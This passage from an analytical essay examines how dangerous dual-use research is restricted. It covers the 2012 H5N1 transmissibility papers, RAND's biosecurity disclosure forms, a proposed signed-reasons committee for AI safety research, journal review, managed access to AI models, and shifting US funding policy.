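This changed the board's choice. Redaction could have kept the method from most attackers while letting flu specialists use it, but only if there was a working channel for sharing the details. Otherwise it would have kept the details from health officials too. New evidence about the virus was part of the reason for the reversal, but Berns's account suggests that the lack of a working channel mattered at least as much. Paul Keim, the board's chair, was disappointed that the Geneva meeting did not want redacted papers published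 quickly, because he thought that even without the details they could have encouraged policy makers to build up defences against influenza.

In March all the members, including the six in the minority, said a secure way to share sensitive research was critically needed. It is probably too late to arrange this once a dispute has begun, because every week spent arranging it also delays the health officials.

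### What followed publication

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and Fouchier's appeared in *Science* later that year. No one is known to have used either paper in an attack. This is only slightly reassuring, because 14 years is too short a time to rule out a small added risk.

The benefits of the 2012 papers are harder to trace. Virologists are still interested in which mutations matter, and in December 2024 *Science* published a study showing that a single mutation could make the H5N1 found in cattle bind preferentially to human receptors, the molecules it attaches to on human cells. But the later work does not show that the 2012 papers improved a vaccine or provided earlier warning. Showing that would require finding a decision that officials made because of the papers and working out what they would have done otherwise.

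The clearest effects were on research itself. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses until it had a new policy, which took until December 2017. Temporary restrictions can last much longer than expected, particularly if they end only when a committee finishes its work.

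### RAND's forms

The research organisation RAND has since written a procedure for its own biosecurity centre, which Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. It starts long before there is a manuscript:

1. When proposing a project, the lead researcher says whether it might produce hazardous information. If it might, she describes the possible harm, who could cause it, and what benefits would be lost by restricting the information. This takes less than half an hour.
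2. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through, she answers 16 more detailed questions. She scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5.
3. The centre's leaders use her average scores to place the project on a five-by-five grid. They can call in independent reviewers.
4. The grid suggests one of four outcomes: publish everything, publish without the methods or sensitive data, share the results only with selected people, or do not do the research.
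5. The researcher completes both forms again at the end, before publication.

The main strength of this procedure is that researchers answer its questions early, while they can still change the project. The questions also cover benefits, which people worried about misuse tend to forget. But the person who wants to do the work assigns the scores, and the final decision always stays inside the centre.

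The likelihood scores are too coarse for rare catastrophes. RAND took them from a scale that American intelligence agencies use, and merged its two lowest ranges into one that runs up to 20%. Both versions of the invented epidemic paper would therefore get a 1 for likelihood, although under the expected-harm test, one should be restricted and the other released. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that 0.01% and 1% fall into the same band, and recommend calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but severe events. That exception would cover almost all information that could help cause an epidemic.

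### Signed reasons and an end date

Under RAND's procedure, outsiders learn little about a particular decision to restrict. To fix this in AI safety research, Navaie (July 2026) proposes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a committee decide each restriction. Its members would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but the most consequential claims would still need a named external reviewer.

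The committee would sign a document with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the harm is and how large it would be;
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk;
- which of four levels applies: full release, redaction, vetted access or delayed release;
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

If any part of the case for a restriction is missing, that is a reason to refuse it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want secrecy. A public log would then record the level of restriction, the date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members. Anyone could challenge the decision before a new committee, with at least half its members new to the case.

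The signed document should also require a committee to consider what would be lost by withholding the material and whether an attacker could get it elsewhere. As it stands, a committee could complete all five parts honestly and still approve a restriction that prevents nothing and delays a useful defence.

A spy could use a public log to learn which laboratory has something worth stealing. For most AI research, that risk is probably worth taking so that critics can see how often people claim an exception. If an entry concerns a new way to make a weapon, the committee might have to show it only to a regulator.

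The end date is the most useful part of Navaie's proposal, which requires every restriction to have either an end date or a condition for lifting it, and lets people challenge a restriction that outlasts that limit. When a journal withheld the sequence of botulinum toxin H until an antidote existed, it set a condition but no date for reviewing whether the condition still made sense. The proposal would be stronger if restrictions ended automatically unless the committee signed a new statement of reasons, because outsiders may not know enough to mount a challenge. So far this is one person's proposal, and nobody has tested the committee procedure in practice.

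### Journals and AI companies

One institution's procedures do little to stop an author from publishing elsewhere. On 30 September 2025 the WHO brought together major scientific publishers, journal editors and a publisher of preprints, papers released before peer review. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes existing practices in which authors declare possible risks, experts review them, and editors escalate difficult cases. Participants at the meeting worried that journals define dual-use research differently and that authors have other ways to publish.

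The unilateralist's curse also applies to journals. If five journals each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, an author who tried them all would have a 58% chance of getting it accepted. Common definitions would help, but if journals agreed on every decision, one mistaken rejection could keep a paper out of all of them. Telling the next journal why the last one hesitated would probably be better than binding it to the last one's decision. The meeting called for more consistent assessment and more expertise in new fields, but it did not create a body with the power to decide.

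AI developers have found managed access easier than virologists did. A developer tests what its model can do, chooses which abilities to limit, and vets the organisations that want to use them. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. A vetted scientist can copy a paper, but someone using a model on a company's servers never has the model itself, so the company can watch for misuse and withdraw access without waiting for an international agreement.

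A company that withholds information from only some users has to know who its users are. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company could comply only by cutting off everyone. A company's restraint also applies only to its own models. If five companies have similar models and each decides alone whether to let anyone download its model, the company most optimistic about the risks can make the hazardous information available even if the other four refuse.

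Of the five premises in the argument for restriction, these procedures test some much better than others.

| | RAND's forms | Navaie's committee | Journal review | Managed access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The harm would be grave** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by testing what the model can do |
| **Misuse is likely enough** | In broad bands | Yes, in words | Yes, in words | Partly; tests show ability, not intent |
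| **Withholding would lower that likelihood** | Partly, by asking how new and accessible the information is | No | Not as a separate question | Sometimes, by comparison with other models |
| **The harm prevented outweighs what is lost** | Yes | Only whether a milder restriction would work | Yes | Partly, by limiting only some abilities |
| **The right party is judging** | No; leaders may call in reviewers | Yes, through outsiders, names and appeals | No; editors decide | No; the developer decides |

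None of them asks directly how much difference withholding would make, although this is where many arguments for restriction fail. RAND's forms come closest.

### Where United States policy stands

The US government has mostly controlled dangerous biological research through its funding. Its first general policy came out on 29 March 2012, the day before the board announced its reversal. The policy covered federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins that was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. Officials had to weigh the risks and benefits of this research before funding it.

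In February 2013 the health department added a stricter framework for H5N1, with seven criteria that a project had to meet. One was that no safer method could answer the question. Another, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers the most important, was that the virus could arise naturally. If a virus would never appear outside a laboratory, making it for a study creates the very danger that the study is supposed to protect people from. The framework also had the department review each project, instead of leaving the decision to the agency that wanted to fund it.

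A new policy in May 2024 combined these approaches. It required that a project's benefits justify the risk of a pandemic, but Epstein criticises it for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. The policy applied only to government-funded research, and covering private laboratories would have required new regulations or a new law.

The policy lasted only until 5 May 2025, when an executive order set it aside. In October 2025, Atanda and colleagues listed that order as the only American dual-use policy in force. The government adopted the policy's replacement in July 2026, which ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

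This settles much less about publication than about funding. A journal can still receive a worrying paper from a foreign or privately funded laboratory, and American editors have less help deciding what to do with it than *Science* and *Nature* had in 2011. Atanda and colleagues cite an analysis which found that governments and scientists have rarely consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) on difficult experiments, and that the board has not offered such advice since the bird flu dispute.

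### Fixed categories or case-by-case judgement

A list of forbidden or restricted subjects is hard to manipulate. An adviser who wants a particular verdict can double a few uncertain estimates, but a rule based on named viruses and planned effects does not use those estimates. The 2012 policy would have covered Fouchier's experiment whether he called the virus terrifying or mild. Authors also know in advance what to expect, and an official cannot as easily approve a friend's project.

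Lists miss new hazards. The February 2013 framework covered only H5N1. Within weeks China was reporting deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, but the department did not add it until August. The 2012 policy also left out the mousepox experiment, because it applied only if both the effect and the organism were on its lists, and mousepox was not a listed organism. Yet that experiment had alarmed people because it showed how to defeat a vaccine, which Rappert lists among the seven kinds of experiment that the US National Academies proposed reviewing in 2003. RAND wrote its own forms partly because the government's lists did not cover subjects such as AI in biology.

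Categories can also be too wide. "Gain-of-function" can refer to any mutation that gives an organism a new property, and most of those are harmless. According to Epstein, this ambiguity complicated American policy and public debate for a decade. The 2026 policy relies heavily on the word "dangerous" to narrow the category, so whoever interprets that word will in effect be judging case by case.

Categories do not completely prevent manipulation either. Several American policies apply to results that someone could "reasonably anticipate", so a scientist can avoid review by saying she doesn't expect such results. RAND's process ends early if the researcher answers no to the first question and her managers agree.

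Reviewers who decide case by case can respond to evidence, as the board did in March 2012, but their decision depends on who they are and what they have heard. Separate panels of virologists, security officials and people living near infected poultry might well have reached three different decisions on the same two papers.

The 2013 framework used categories to decide which projects needed review, and judgement to decide what should happen to them. This division probably suits most research. The categories can be fairly broad, since a project flagged by mistake is delayed by a few weeks rather than banned. An outright ban by category makes more sense for things like working weapon designs, which have little lawful use and where an official's discretion could do more harm than good.

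Even a broad list of categories will miss unexpected hazards like the mousepox result, so an editor needs a way to request review of a paper that fits none of them. She could hold the paper for 60 days while two outside specialists read it separately, then publish it unless they give signed reasons for a longer delay. The hold needs that default because the bird flu researchers' 60-day pause on their work had no such condition and lasted a year.
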